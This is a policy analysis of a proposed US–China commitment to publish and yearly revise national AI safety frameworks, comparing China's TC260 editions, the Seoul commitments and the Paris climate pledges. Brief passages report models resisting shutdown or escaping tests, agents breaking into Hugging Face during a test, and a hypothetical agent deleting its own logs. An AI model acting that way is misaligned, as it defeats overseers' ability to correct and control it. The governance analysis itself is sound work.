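- In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability, according to its own system card.
- In April Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's skill at finding software flaws.
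- In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3.
- In September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at "Critical", the top cyber level on its scale.

OpenAI went from its first "High" model to its first "Critical" one in about seven months. The January framework would still have had 16 months left.

### Dates, triggers and consultation

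The main advantage of a fixed date is that work on the next version can begin without anyone having to admit that the current one is outdated. Revisions on the 12-month cycle in the draft commitment would have covered all four events by January 2027. The US government currently works far more slowly. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and promised a formal review by 2028.

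Even with yearly revisions, a framework can be out of date for almost 12 months if something important happens just after publication. A commitment could therefore require an early revision after certain events. Two worth including are a model crossing a published danger threshold and an incident in the upper two levels of a severity scale. Both would probably have happened more than once between April and September 2026, and no agency can rewrite a long document that often. The agency could instead publish a supplement of a few pages within 90 days, or a note explaining why the text needs no change. The trigger must be something outsiders can see, such as a developer's own announcement. If the threshold is classified, as it is under the June executive order, the public can't tell when a revision is due.

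Companies already have a say in both countries. According to OhmyNews, TC260 drew on 26 research institutes, universities and companies for version 3.0 of its framework. The White House took edits from selected companies on its unpublished testing framework. Companies know the technology best but benefit from lenient rules. Thirty days of public comment on each draft would let hospitals, network operators and independent researchers respond. Experts from the other country could comment too, without their government gaining a veto.

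### How China revised its framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best available example of a national framework under regular revision.

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main kinds of risk | Flaws in AI itself; harm from its use | Adds knock-on effects on society | Keeps all three; treats AI agents and robots as separate subjects |
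| Reused and open models | Flaws can spread from a base model to others built on it | Criminals can also train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
| Loss of control | A brief warning about the future | Humans keep the final decision; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown or escaping tests |
| Grading of risks | A call to classify and grade systems | Three factors: intelligence, type of use and scale | Five levels |

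Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 of the framework as a declaration and version 2.0 as an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures covering each stage of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and those who deploy a system should check outside tools for vulnerabilities. This is an improvement because a checker can ask a company whether it has done these things.

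Anyone checking how a framework has changed has to compare the editions directly, since even well-informed summaries get the changes wrong. Some of what looked new in 2.0 was already in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts the misuse of AI for weapons among the risks that show how far 2.0 had moved on. Version 2.0 does discuss the subject in more detail, but 1.0 already warned that AI could help non-experts design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and called for keeping sensitive data about them out of training sets. A passage on AI upsetting the traditional social order, which China Daily (2025) quoted in its coverage of 2.0, also closely matches a sentence in 1.0. Geopolitechs makes the opposite mistake by crediting 1.0 with all three kinds of risk, although its text has only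 two.

The new text on open models in version 2.0 lacks detail. Sheehan and Singer call its countermeasures unsatisfying because it says only that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened", without specifying who should do this or how.

TC260's follow-up was more impressive. Four months after releasing version 1.0, it published a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer take this as evidence that the framework is written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies rather than for foreign readers.

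Version 3.0 responded to a larger change in the technology. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar interviewed on state television, said that since late 2025 models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks (杭州网). If China had waited two years after version 2.0 to update the framework, the new appendix on agents would not have appeared until September 2027. According to OhmyNews, the appendix calls for giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for risky operations, and cancelling an agent's credentials when it goes out of service.

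The revision also covered very recent events. TC260 cites break-ins during tests, which closely resemble the Hugging Face attack two months earlier. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, had called for vigilance about such break-ins by frontier models, Outlook India reported. The revision was this quick partly because the attack happened in July and the framework comes out in September. If the attack had happened in October, readers might have waited 11 months for a version that covered it.

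TC260 could make its changes easier to follow. The preface to version 3.0 says in general terms that the committee updated the risk categories and adjusted the countermeasures, but the contents page lists no record of changes. For example, version 1.0 proposed registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability, and readers who want to know what happened to that proposal have to search both later editions.

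### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish their own safety frameworks. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each framework would state the thresholds at which the company considered a risk intolerable and how it would keep risks below them. If it couldn't do so for a model, it would not develop or deploy that model. The companies were to release details before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

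Ten of the 16 had published a framework by March 2025, judging by METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents. The six without one were Zhipu AI, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung, although IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The ten include xAI, whose document was only a draft. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, but it took six months to do so.

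Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), had not published a framework by the deadline. METR also listed 01.AI and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers, among the companies without frameworks, though they may have published something since. Chinese companies had made similar promises at home on adversarial testing and on disclosing what their models can and can't do. European, Korean and American signatories missed the same deadline, and the commitments carried no penalty. This suggests that Zhipu's failure to publish had more to do with a weak obligation than with Chinese hostility to the idea.

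The companies that published frameworks have kept revising them, making some requirements stricter and others looser. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks in September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made the biggest change. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for a more capable model, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 also introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports, so outsiders may have more information about what Anthropic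 is doing but less assurance that it will pause development.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds, though its defenders can make a serious argument that a pause by one careful company would just let a less careful one take the lead. The revision would have fully complied with a rule that only required companies to publish and update their frameworks.

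### The Paris agreement's deadlines

Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, each country submits a new national pledge every five years. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last and is due at least nine months before that year's climate conference, so that others have time to study it.

The deadline for the latest round of climate pledges was 10 February 2025. According to the news site Carbon Brief, 13 of the 195 parties met it. The UN climate secretariat had received 64 new pledges by the end of September. China submitted its pledge about nine months late, shortly before the conference in Brazil. The United States submitted its pledge early, in December 2024, but President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the Paris Agreement the following month.

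Missing the deadline did little harm to any government's reputation, because almost all of them had missed it. The conference was harder to ignore, because leaders and journalists would be asking about the pledges there. A US–China deadline should therefore fall shortly before a meeting that both presidents expect to attend. The draft's deadline of 30 September would usually fall a few weeks before the autumn APEC and G20 summits. With only two parties, a late government couldn't point to many others that were also late, but if both were late, each could use the other as an excuse.

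### When a revision weakens the text

The Paris rule that each pledge must go further than the last has not always worked. In 2020 Brazil confirmed its target of cutting emissions to 43 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, but it had revised its estimate of 2005 emissions upwards, so it could emit about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Brazil later corrected this.

A government could do the same to an AI framework by keeping the sentence "developers should test every covered model" and narrowing the definition of "covered". A ban on weaker revisions would achieve little unless someone compared the definitions too. The ban could also do harm, because agencies need to drop tests that every new model passes and rules that prove useless. People will also disagree about what counts as weaker. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation,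 diversity and climate change from its framework. Some readers would call that a loss of protection, while the administration saw it as removing ideology.

A better rule would allow cuts but require the government to list and explain them. Neither government has proposed such a revision clause, but it might read as follows.

> Each revised edition will list every requirement or definition the government has added, removed or changed, and give the reason for each change. Earlier editions will stay online. If a model crosses a published danger threshold, or a serious or extreme incident occurs, [Agency] will publish a supplement within 90 days or explain why the text needs no change. [Agency] will publish each draft for 30 days of public comment and list those who commented.

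### Was it published, is it complete, is it followed?

Anyone can check whether a government has published its framework by the deadline. Whoever checks should save a dated copy, because governments can edit or remove web pages. The leaders' understanding on military AI cannot be checked this way because there is no text.

Checking whether a framework contains the core elements takes judgement. The table of contents is not enough, because a chapter called "Incident response" may not name an office or set a deadline. One American and one Chinese reader could separately score the same text in both languages and publish their disagreements.

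It is much harder to find out whether anyone follows the framework. Inspections by the other country are unlikely. After the September summit, Trump said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up", as CBS News reported. Outlook India reports that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic advocates, and relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. Outsiders therefore have to piece together other evidence:

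- In the United States they can use company reports, GAO audits, congressional hearings, lawsuits and statements from employees. They can query closed models but usually can't test them with the safeguards off.
- In China they can see which services have completed the filing process, but not the test results. A yearly count of the regulators' spot checks that 央广网 described, with their outcomes, would be an easy thing to ask for.
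- Researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and test it for dangerous abilities. In this respect they can examine many leading Chinese models more closely than closed American ones.

Even a good independent test can't fully show whether a developer followed the framework. If researchers find that a model can attack company networks, they still don't know whether its developer skipped the required test or ran it and released the model despite the result. A framework can provide this information by requiring developers to publish the date and result of each test.

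### How much proof companies gave

The best evidence on this problem comes from the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories. They used the original wording to break the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024, and 0 if not.

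The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

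A zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and that they may have security reasons for saying little. Some of the low scorers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are also not mainly model developers. But the public can't tell whether a company that scored zero has excellent undisclosed security or none, because the White House created no way to monitor the promises.

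Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state their goal and what evidence would show success, and that they fit the business of the company making them. They also recommend that companies report on what they have done, for instance after six months, and show whether they changed anything because of the commitment. Governments should also show what they changed. China would probably have issued a new framework in September 2027 anyway, so it should say which parts it added because of the joint commitment.

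The public could end up with as little evidence under the White House Accord, whose auditors report to company boards.

### A ten-item checklist

The checklist below uses a lenient standard for each country. A "yes" means that at least one current national government document satisfies the item, even if only for some companies or agencies.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a single public text that serves as the national framework? | No, several partial ones | Yes, version 3.0 |
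| 2. Does one named body answer for the whole text? | No | Yes, TC260 |
| 3. Has a new edition come out in the past 12 months? | No; the accord is new but has no second edition | Yes |
| 4. Has the government set a date for the next edition? | No; NIST plans only a review by 2028 | No date announced, though one has appeared every September |
| 5. Does the text provide for a record of changes? | Yes, NIST's framework has a version table | No separate record |
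| 6. Can readers tell which models developers should test before release? | No, the threshold is classified | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| 7. Are there public thresholds for frontier dangers such as cyberattacks? | No | No, the published pass marks mostly concern content |
| 8. Do companies know where to report incidents, and how fast? | No, only under state laws | Yes, for network incidents |
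| 9. Must operators publish facts about high-risk uses? | Yes, federal agencies only | No |
| 10. Does a public body regularly publish findings on whether developers comply? | No | No |

China scores five out of ten and the United States scores two. If California's SB 53 counted, items 6 and 8 would become "yes" for the United States, raising its score to four.

The totals are less useful than the individual answers. China's "yes" on item 6 doesn't cover a powerful model that a company uses only in-house, and the US "yes" on item 9 doesn't cover private hospitals or utilities. A government could also improve its score quickly by publishing a poor document.

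Both countries fail items 4, 7 and 10, so a joint commitment could add most there. China could set a date for the next edition with almost no extra effort, since TC260 already keeps to one. Publishing thresholds would be harder for the United States, which would have to replace a secret benchmark with something outsiders can read. Issuing regular findings on compliance would be hardest for both countries, because the findings could embarrass companies that each government wants to succeed.

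Four omissions suggest that a framework is empty, however long it is:

- **No dates.** Words such as "regularly" and "in due course" leave a government free to wait for years without ever being late.
- **No responsible body.** If a sentence says that testing "should be strengthened", ask who should do it. If the text gives no answer, nobody has failed when nothing happens.
- **No thresholds.** A promise to address "serious risks" can't be broken if the text never says when a risk becomes serious. The Seoul commitments left companies to set their own thresholds, which at least gave critics a standard to hold them to.
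- **No record of changes.** Without one, a government can delete a requirement and present the new edition as an improvement, and readers will notice only if they kept the old one.

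## What stands in the way of an agreement, and how each obstacle might be handled

Officials in both countries could fill most of the gaps in their published rules within a year if their leaders told them to. The leaders' decision is political and involves disputes over issues such as chips and Taiwan, which no safety framework can settle.

### Rivalry and domestic politics

Trump's public position on AI rules changed within a day. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he had warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails". The two statements are compatible if he objects mainly to rules that other countries write for American companies. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", but also saying at the APEC summit that "we have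 to watch it".

American politics gives Trump reasons both to restrict AI and to leave it alone. NPR reported that voters from both parties showed in the midterm elections that they opposed unrestricted data centre construction, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. But Trump himself said at a press conference, as quoted by Frudd, that "whoever wins SI wins", and opponents can cite that against any rule that slows companies down.

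Beijing also rejects calls to hold back its AI industry. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide and continued limits on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Two weeks later Trump told reporters that China's aim was similar, saying "they want to stop our progress", CBS News reported. Each government suspects that the other wants to slow its rival's AI development so that the rival falls behind.

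Chinese officials don't object to safety measures as such. In May, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to the AI Safety in China newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The head of the Ministry of State Security has since called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

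A promise to publish a framework doesn't require anyone to slow AI development, and negotiators could say so in the text: "This commitment sets no limit on the scale or pace of AI development." Companies would quote that sentence whenever an official asked them to delay a release, but it would let Trump sign without contradicting himself and would remove Beijing's main objection. Trump's staff also need a proposal for the "joint guardrails", which nobody has described. They are more likely to use a short draft that is ready before the Miami summit than one that arrives after he has changed his mind again.

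### Suspicion of the other side's motives

Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, said that China used AI safety meetings under President Biden mainly "to gather information about the United States". Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* quotes her but gives no example. Every government goes to such talks partly to learn about the other, so her complaint is serious only if China shared little in return, as she implies.

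Americans have other reasons for suspicion. In September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training a model on a better one's answers to copy its abilities. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Anthropic had earlier accused Beijing of using the company's Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Neither side is blameless, though, since Axios also reported that the NSA was testing Mythos.

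Chinese critics say that American talk of safety disguises an effort to contain China. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. That reading is hostile, but Amodei did ask China to cooperate on pacing while asking Washington to keep China behind. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the critics more to cite when he said that the United States could hold safety talks "because we are in the lead", a remark quoted in the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*.

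In May, Cai Cuihong, a scholar of AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, set out conditions for cooperation. She would accept mutual exchanges on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively into" frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also wants the talks to be limited to high-risk issues and the results to be open to developing countries. AI Safety in China points out that views like hers are not official policy but shape the debate in Beijing.

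Separate national frameworks meet her main condition almost automatically, because China would write its own. The common headings are the weak point, because a finished list from American negotiators would look like the folding-in she rejects. The negotiators would do better to start from TC260's framework and show that testing and incident response already appear in it.

Her condition about openness matters because both governments are recruiting supporters. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries have signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 parties have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. The commitment could state that anyone may reuse its headings, and neither side would lose anything by this.

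The risk of information gathering is limited because each government chooses what to include in its public document. If both publish on the same day, neither can wait to read the other's document before publishing its own.

### "Safe", "secure" and "controllable"

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security". An American who reads "AI safety" probably thinks of a model that helps a terrorist or escapes its operators' control. A Chinese official may also think of political stability. "Controllable", from the phrase of Xi's that Kimmel warned about, is just as ambiguous.

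American officials haven't been precise either. When reporters asked Trump in May whether the guardrails he had discussed concerned biological, nuclear or cyber risks, he nodded and said, "Could be, yeah", according to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy.

| Word | What American officials may mean | What Chinese officials may mean | Wording that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The model gives no dangerous help and obeys its operators | The same, and its answers don't threaten political stability | A list of the dangers that developers test for |
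| Secure | Thieves can't copy the model's weights | No foreign government or supplier can interfere with the system | "The developer logs all access to the weights" |
| Controllable | Staff can stop the system | Staff can stop it, and China can build it without foreign technology | "The developer can stop every copy it hosts within one hour" |
| Malicious use | Crime, terrorism and perhaps distillation | Crime, terrorism and perhaps content that the state forbids | A list of the uses |

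Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's CISS has proposed a dialogue on terminology. That would help, but negotiating definitions could easily take two years and produce nothing. A quicker method is to give both delegations the same ten cases and ask whether the commitment should cover each one. The cases might include a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, an agent that deletes its own logs, a company that distils a rival's model, and a chatbot that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The two sides would list the cases they agree on in a bilingual annex and leave the others out. If leaders want to include the words "safe" and "controllable", they can put them in the preamble, where they would create no obligations.

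### Officials who understand the models and officials who can decide

Asia Society argues that bureaucracy may limit the dialogue more immediately than mistrust does. In both countries, most of the people who can evaluate an advanced model have no authority over it, and most of those with authority lack staff who can evaluate it. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

On the American side, CAISI has the most testing expertise but no authority to stop a release. It is also politically exposed. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The June executive order then gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, and only an advisory role to NIST, CAISI's parent body. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the order's pre-release access would connect to CAISI's testing.

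China's foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks but lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that regulate AI. The nearest Chinese counterpart to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes unveiled in February 2025. The network does no testing itself, but several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, so inviting it to official talks would be awkward.

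Accounts of the 2024 Geneva meeting differ over how this gap affected the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire has a similar recollection and says the Chinese diplomats concentrated on American chip controls. Asia Society, which blames the channel's collapse on generalist staffing, is more critical of the Americans and counts Chhabra's and Center's offices among the generalists.

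These accounts all come from the American side, and they are compatible, since the American delegation could have known much more about AI than the Chinese one and still have had no power over any model. The remedy depends on why China sent diplomats. If China wasn't serious about the talks, Hart's proposal to judge future talks by whether Chinese technical experts attend is a good test. If no Chinese agency had both the technical knowledge and the authority, any engineers who attended would be unable to agree to anything. In July, China was rumoured to be considering Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, for the first meeting. He would have brought plenty of authority but little technical knowledge.

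By Hart's test, the talks have been unimpressive so far in 2026. The officials publicly identified with them, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, also run the trade negotiations.

A negotiator could ask each leader to name one official who can give orders to the relevant agencies and one technical deputy who has run evaluations. The deputies might come from CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The same people should attend every meeting, because much of what they learn will be about how the other government works. Kimmel also suggests that Washington ask companies and researchers for written comments before the talks, as it did for the new US–China Board of Trade after the May summit.

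Each government writes its national framework at home, so this work depends less on matching delegations than most forms of cooperation do. Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce a workable structure, but the two governments could publish their first frameworks well before then.

### Chips, Taiwan and access to American models

Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies that can't import the best American chips had been renting computing time from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, and the new rule is meant to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China access to more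 than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Chips already installed can also need authorisation if the data centre starts serving Chinese customers on that scale.

*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes punitive action on technology just before such meetings. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society, had already described the Chinese objection in September. If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

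China seems able to publish its own AI safety rules without American chips, which is one reason to keep the dispute over chip export controls out of this agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander and McGuire disagree about the purpose of the talks, but they all want chips kept out of them. Kimmel adds that the two governments already have economic channels for that dispute. Keeping the issues separate suits Washington, which keeps its controls and still gets safety talks, so China could fairly ask for something in return. But that request would be hard to justify for a commitment to publish frameworks, since China already publishes one every year.

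The November meeting offers some evidence that the two subjects can be separated. It went ahead despite the new rule, and Xi still called for coordination on AI risks. One meeting doesn't prove much, and China may retaliate later.

A second reason to keep chips out is that American chip policy is unstable. NPR reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling chips to China while Bessent was more hawkish, and that Trump said he wanted to sell only "older chips" but would accept selling none. Officials will review licence applications under the new rule case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could loosen controls quietly or tighten them further. If the framework commitment mentioned chips, each change would raise the question of whether someone had broken the commitment.

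Disputes over Taiwan can disrupt an AI agreement even when the text is unrelated to Taiwan. Beijing might suspend talks over a visit or an arms sale. Careless wording could also bring Taiwan's status into the negotiation. A reference to Pax Silica would do so, because Taiwan endorsed that initiative's principles through a separate joint statement, and so would an invitation to other countries to join. Inviting "UN member states" would exclude Taiwan and annoy Congress, while inviting "all governments" might annoy Beijing. The text can avoid this choice by stating that anyone may reuse the headings.

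A newer Chinese grievance is the lack of access to American models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April, it set up a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The programme has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but no Chinese organisation is included, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The US government later restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society writes that in Washington this argument can easily sound like a request for sensitive technology.

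The researchers are right about testing, but their conclusion doesn't follow for a joint commitment, because each country would test its own developers' models. China's remaining interest is in defending its networks, and the United States could help with that while keeping the model to itself. If Mythos finds a flaw in open-source software, Anthropic can tell the maintainers, and a Chinese bank that uses the software then gets the repair along with everyone else.

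### Open-weight models

MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all of China's models are open because Chinese developers want companies at home and abroad to build on them. Roytburg described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI in the week of the September summit. According to Asia Society, the American order in June that barred foreigners from using one of Anthropic's models could also push other countries to consider Chinese open models that Washington can't switch off.

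American policy supports open models too. The AI Action Plan credits them with "geostrategic value" and promises a supportive environment. US negotiators who demanded that China close its models would therefore be asking for something their own government opposes at home. MacCarthy and Schonander think China would see such pressure as an indirect way to make it less competitive. Cai Cuihong has warned against using AI security to justify treating open-source models as a security threat.

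Critics of Beijing have a real concern about open-weight models, because a developer can't recall one once people have downloaded it. The usual compromise is a neutral rule that requires the same tests for open and closed models. But a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can still sell access with safeguards and monitoring, while the only safe response for an open-weight model may be to keep the weights private. Most developers of open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese negotiators will notice that the rule would restrict their country's developers more.

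Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for a rule that falls more heavily on American companies, such as a requirement to test models before a developer gives them broad autonomy on its own networks. The companies with the strongest unreleased models are American. A negotiator could offer this requirement together with one for testing before release, under a single heading on when testing happens. Each framework would then name who decides whether a model that fails can be released, without promising to ban its release.

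The two governments could also research how to give open-weight models safeguards that users can't remove. Nobody knows how to do this, and MacCarthy and Schonander think the problem would benefit from joint work. If the research succeeded, it would make Chinese open models safer without restricting them.

### Agreements that do not last

American AI policy often changes with the president, and sometimes within a single term. In June 2026 Trump rescinded and replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI. The new chip rule formally cancels a Biden-era export rule, which the Commerce Department had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The government also barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, then lifted the restriction on one of them within about a month. American agencies lose much of their leadership every four years, according to Asia Society.

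Under the draft commitment, editions would be due in September 2027 and September 2028. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so the third edition would depend on a successor who had not made the commitment to Xi.

China has the steadier publishing record, but it has repeatedly cut off contact after a crisis, as it did over Taiwan in 2022. The current calm may not last long. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by just two months, and The Diplomat quotes Trump saying of the 2025 trade deal that "every year, we'll renegotiate".

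Each country can publish its framework without meeting the other, so a suspended dialogue need not interrupt publication. TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025, during a trade war. However, nobody had linked that edition to the United States. Once Xi has promised updates to an American president, China could show displeasure by withholding them, so a joint commitment could make China's annual revision less reliable than it is now. The clause that keeps each country's promise independent of the other's reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

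The most important choice for the American text is which body issues it. Biden's executive order on AI lasted about 15 months. NIST's voluntary framework, published nine months before that order, is still in use, although Trump's administration has told NIST to edit it. A document from a standards agency seems to survive a change of president better than one issued by a president. Congress could add more protection with a one-sentence requirement that the Commerce Department publish a new edition each year. That would not be easy to pass, but it would be far easier than a law regulating companies.

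### What former negotiators and safety experts expect

Kimmel's poll of seven former US officials and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work also shows which topics might come first. The respondents rated the 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

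Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would happen. The former officials put only two topics above even odds, while the second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four came out ahead:

- the risk that models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
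- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

If one official changed a score from 1 to 5, that group's average would move by almost 0.6 points, so the poll is too small to distinguish between topics with similar scores. Most of the respondents were Kimmel's contacts and may share his view that modest talks are worthwhile, and the officials were all American. The pessimism of people who have sat through these negotiations is still worth taking seriously, and it fits the record of suspended talks.

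The officials' low scores for dialogue don't apply directly to publishing frameworks, which is mostly domestic work. The poll is more useful for choosing which topics to put first. Three of its four leading topics concern misuse that neither government wants, so AI help with biological and chemical weapons would be a sensible first entry under the heading on testing.

### Is publishing worth the effort?

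A sceptic could argue that the commitment would change almost nothing. China would issue its next framework anyway, and the United States could compile one from existing texts. Both presidents would present themselves as responsible leaders of a dangerous technology, but no company would test more models than before. Kimmel's list of reasons to talk without acting also includes improving one's image and stalling binding rules.

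The record on cyber norms supports the sceptic. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, years of talks produced a shared vocabulary but not shared constraints. Publishing could even do harm. CAISI has a small staff, and writing a framework could take months away from testing. The White House could also cite a weak federal framework as proof that the country no longer needs state laws, which are the only binding American rules on frontier developers. That is the most serious objection, because the public could end up less protected than it is now.

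Supporters can first point out that little else is achievable. According to VOA, McGuire said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, and Xiao Qian calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic". Publishing needs no treaty, inspectors or chips, and very little trust. China has a text, and the White House has written one on testing but keeps it private. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic goal is to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Publishing two frameworks would start that conversation in writing.

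Even a dull framework can be useful if it names the offices responsible for AI safety. The incident channel would have a point of contact if the American text named an office to receive incident reports, and CAISI would have a counterpart if the Chinese text named a body to evaluate frontier risks. Officials in both capitals have put off these decisions because several agencies want the job, and a deadline announced by both presidents is one of the few things that might force a choice.

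Sceptics are right that existing documents could satisfy a commitment that only requires each side to "publish a framework". A commitment that also required what the frameworks now lack, such as a date for the next edition and public danger thresholds, would be harder to meet that way. The United States has more to add, so most of the benefit would come from its side. Either version would take little effort, and negotiators should limit what they give for it. It justifies some months of staff time and a paragraph in a summit text, but not a concession on chips or a federal law overriding state AI laws.
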